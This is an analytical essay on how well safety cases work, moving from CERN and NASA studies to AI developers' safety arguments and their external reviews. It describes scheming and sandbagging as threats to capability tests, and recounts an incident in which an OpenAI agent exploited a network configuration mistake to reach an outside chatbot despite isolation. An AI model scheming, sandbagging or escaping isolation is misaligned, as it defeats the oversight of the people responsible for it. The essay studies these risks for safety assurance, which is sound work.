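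The ten doubts matter most in judging the case's value, but the paper doesn't establish whether they were new to CERN. Although they were "not detailed in the public documents", CERN's engineers may have known of them without publishing them. The study reports no change to the collider as a result of the case. The team also used the case to propose indicators for CERN to monitor, and CERN replied that these corresponded to measurements it already tracked.

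Viger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one system, with unusually good documentation, long after its designers had finished. They expect lower precision and recall for less mature systems. A case written this late is unlikely to influence the design, but it can preserve the designers' reasoning when they retire.

Writing the case exposed six places where one branch depended on another, a benefit that a list of hazards might not have provided. All six came up through defeaters. For example, the equipment that absorbs the beam can cope only if the particles have their normal density, which the equipment doesn't control. The branch about the monitors dealt with that condition.

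### Projects with and without a case

The collider study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have found the same ten doubts sooner. Such comparisons are hard to find. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, partly because controlled studies are lacking. All three work at the University of York, where GSN began, so they have no obvious motive to play down the evidence.

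NASA commissioned the most direct study of how effective assurance cases are in practice, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). Habli and colleagues extract seven claims from the report, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, offer an efficient route to certification and provide a robust way to establish due diligence. None of the seven is directly about reducing accidents or injuries, and several are about satisfying other parties. The report relies on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work. Habli and colleagues consider the claims a valuable start but too broad to test easily.

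A 2015 report for NASA by the same three authors describes twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviews ways to evaluate a case. Examples like these can show that people use the method, but not what would have happened without it. For the same reason, Habli and colleagues regard accounts of large projects that succeeded with a safety case as little more than detailed anecdotes.

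Few other safety activities have better evidence behind them, so the lack of evidence for safety cases doesn't favour the alternatives much. But a safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only because it takes money from other safety work. Some critics think companies would do more good by spending that money on detailed standards for each kind of product. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods and explain how each is supposed to change what engineers do.

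Habli's team gives the example of comparing three options for aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the set of documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first examine whether engineers understood and controlled the hazards better, and then count safety events caused by software over five years. The team suggests that a clearer, more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If both predictions were right, managers could have good reason to doubt the value of a case for a familiar product, but not for a new one.

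Testing whether assurance cases reduce accidents by counting accidents alone would take a very large study. Suppose that 5% of products without a case have a serious incident within five years, and that writing a case halves this to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No regulator is likely to let half the products go without a case for an experiment, and few companies would pay to assure the same product twice.

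A smaller experiment could measure a more frequent event, the discovery of a fault. Researchers could plant twenty faults in a realistic pump design and give several teams 90 days each. Half of the teams would write an assurance case, and the other half would spend that time extending the hazard analysis. The number of faults each team found would be a fairer measure of return than a comparison with the price of a collider. Habli and colleagues consider case studies of real projects more practical than experiments. Companies could supply the data for these studies fairly cheaply by logging the hours of everyone who worked on a case, including the reviewers, and every change engineers made to the product because of it.

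## Whether AI developers meet the same obstacles

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, have also started to write structured safety arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follows a model from training to release. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves the model to the next stage, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

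| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated computer systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, with access to source code and internal messages | Training the model to behave as intended, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by individuals and organisations | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

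Evidence that a model is safe in an isolated system does little to show that staff can use it safely, because the safeguards differ.

OpenAI had connected this kind of documentation to safety cases two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In September the company was still working on a framework.

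### What other developers have written

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low. The argument has eight numbered claims, and claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. This claim has the same function as assumption A1 in the pump case, except that Anthropic argues for it. The report also lists limitations that would count as unresolved defeaters in an assurance case, such as the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

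Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which complains that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. External review, which has a section in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), could partly address that complaint. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes.

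Google DeepMind's example from 2025 looks most like a traditional safety case. It argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
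3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, written by six outside reviewers, challenges the first premise with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike accident is a good counterexample because it caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

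The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or had intended it only as research. If it was only research, some of their criticisms would matter less, because a research paper doesn't need to describe every tool and team that the model would work with.

The UK AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

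Makers of autonomous vehicles have more published guidance to work from. UL 4600 lists topics for their safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions published templates for autonomous systems that cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors based on machine learning. Some of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed used checklists from UL 4600, so their complaints about extra work and poor guidance probably apply to autonomous vehicle makers too.

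### Evidence that lasts a few months

Frequent change is the best-documented obstacle. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of AI safety cases and structured arguments, point out that manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, while AI developers keep retraining their models, refreshing the data and adding tools. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier evidence. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know that the model has changed.

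When the pump maker replaced the flow sensor, the valve test remained good evidence, but a retrained model has no obvious equivalent of the valve. All the earlier tests of its behaviour were done on a different version, so somebody has to repeat them or explain why the results still apply. AI developers can repeat many tests automatically, whereas the pump maker would have to recruit nurses again, but reviewing the argument is harder to speed up.

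Google DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. The outside review took six people about one day a week for three months. A manager who received the case on the first day of that period and waited for the review would have had only one month left. The review took about four person-months, not much less than the 92 days spent writing the CERN case. However, the reviewers spent part of that time on a hazard analysis and a system description that they thought the developer should have supplied.

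METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a similar problem with timing. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but assessed models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a new report comes out every three to six months, a disagreement like this may not surface until the next one is due.

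AI developers also have a problem that pump makers don't. The safety case is supported by the model's lack of awareness of its own situation, but that awareness makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to build it. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Assumptions can also fail between updates. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a configuration mistake in the system that looks up network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers, according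 to 日本時事新聞. A claim in an assurance case that research models cannot reach the internet would have been false throughout. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, which gives it more recent evidence for that claim than a single test would.

### Connecting the case to live measurements

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes partly automating these updates. Lee and colleagues describe the method's two main elements as safety performance indicators, which are measurements of the system, and "checkable safety arguments", which connect claims to those measurements. UL 4600 already recommends these indicators for autonomous vehicles.

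An invented example shows how this could work:

1. The developer claims that a model cannot help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack. One supporting claim is that the model solves at most 10 of 100 hacking tasks.
2. Software links this supporting claim to the test and its threshold.
3. The developer trains a new version, and the test runs automatically. The new model solves 14 tasks.
4. The software marks the supporting claim as false and every claim above it as doubtful.
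5. The safety team decides what to do. It can hold the model back, or it can argue instead that filters will block dangerous requests, which requires new evidence about the filters.
6. A reviewer checks the revised argument, and the company keeps the old version for comparison.

The first four steps resemble the change impact analysis described earlier, with a test result as the trigger. They are easy to automate, but the fifth and sixth still depend on people.

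A score below the threshold can also be misleading. A model that would solve 12% of such tasks in the long run still has about a 33% chance of solving ten or fewer in a test of 100. A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and an indicator that depends on the model's effort can't detect this on its own. The outside reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for not ruling out sandbagging.

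Cârlan's team demonstrated the method on a template for hacking ability. Lee and colleagues have since proposed a larger system with three parts. A "builder" would import risk assessments and test results and update the case with each new version. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and its evidence is authentic. A "registry" would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

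The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case make a simpler recommendation, that every case should define what triggers a reassessment, how information from operation feeds back into the hazard analysis, and the model versions, uses and capability levels beyond which the case no longer holds. A company could start with a one-page list that names an owner for each item. This seems sensible because an automated system would need the same decisions.

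### Test results that belong to no claim

Test results at AI companies may be scattered among separate teams, as security evidence was at four of the six companies Mohamad and colleagues studied. This is an inference from other industries, and published documents from AI companies don't establish it. But it is plausible because the evidence for OpenAI's safeguards would have to come from isolation tests, monitoring records, studies of the model's behaviour and measurements of the filters, which require different specialists.

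The outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind described its tests in detail but did not link them to specific safety requirements or say how much statistical confidence each one needed. A reader could therefore learn that the model did badly on a stealth test without knowing how badly it had to do for the safety claim to hold. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

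One cause may be the lack of standards. Car makers can derive many safety requirements from ISO 26262, but Feakins and colleagues find no comparable source for frontier AI and consider this one of the most significant difficulties in writing an assurance case.

### Few patterns and an argument about notation

People who write assurance cases also lack a shared vocabulary. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams can mean different things by a "robustness claim", and that existing templates tend to cover one kind of risk. They offer four patterns of their own, including one for systems that have no agreed right answer to test against, such as software that evaluates bids for government contracts. With this pattern, the case's writer argues that the software is no worse than the process it replaces. This approach is practical, but nobody may ever have shown that the old process was acceptable.

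Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think many AI safety cases have become disconnected from established practice. For example, they object to a template in Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation that attaches evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument in between. The missing explanation is a weakness because few readers are likely to know why a set of hacking tests rules out new kinds of attack. It isn't necessarily a mistake in the notation, since Adelard's rules sometimes allow evidence to be attached directly to a claim.

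Their more serious complaint is that the cases start too late. Developers train a model, look for dangerous behaviour and argue that the model is safe to release because they found none. Aircraft makers also test their products, but their safety arguments rely on design decisions made years before. In the example that Feakins and colleagues draw in GSN, each hazard has separate arguments about development, deployment and the period after release.

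Practitioners in other industries advise starting an assurance case early, and some AI documents do cover the stages before deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and OpenAI's September guidelines cover training itself. But early claims are harder to write for AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a pump designer decides what the pump will do. An early case would therefore need many notes in place of evidence, and the team would have to expect some of its claims to be wrong.

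Beginners in AI have some real examples to read, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish their arguments. The evidence behind those arguments can be harder to see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk, but outside readers can't check how it reached them.

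### Who can review these cases

Reviewing an AI safety case takes knowledge of both safety engineering and machine learning. Nobody appears to have measured how many people have both, so the shortage is largely an inference, with some indirect support from a review of the Google DeepMind case. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, and reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance found problems more readily on the first reading.

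Even people who know the subject disagree about method. Feakins and colleagues object to the suggestion that reviewers should consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, partly because the British Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the evidence does not justify deployment, and found them useful for identifying doubts. Writing counter-cases seems more convincing here because it produced specific objections that the developer could answer.

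The need for independence narrows the choice of reviewers further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for people who understand how tests of AI can go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Earlier reviewers saw much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to go on for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

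AI companies mostly make the final decisions themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, names internal councils at Google DeepMind and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, which reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. The people who approve the argument therefore work for the company that wants to release the model or sit on its board. Internal approval is also common in other industries, but there a regulator or customer often has to accept the case as well.

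### Little testimony from authors

Interviews and surveys of people who write safety cases for AI systems seem to be very rare. The closest study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), reports interviews with machine learning practitioners about two methods for analyzing failures and hazards. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and only limited time with the methods, so their answers are first impressions. The interviews didn't cover safety cases, and some participants couldn't speak freely because of confidentiality.

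The account by the six outside reviewers is more relevant, but it describes only one review of one published case. The reviewers had little contact with the people who wrote the case, who would know whether the hardest part was collecting the results, agreeing on the claims or getting managers to read the argument.
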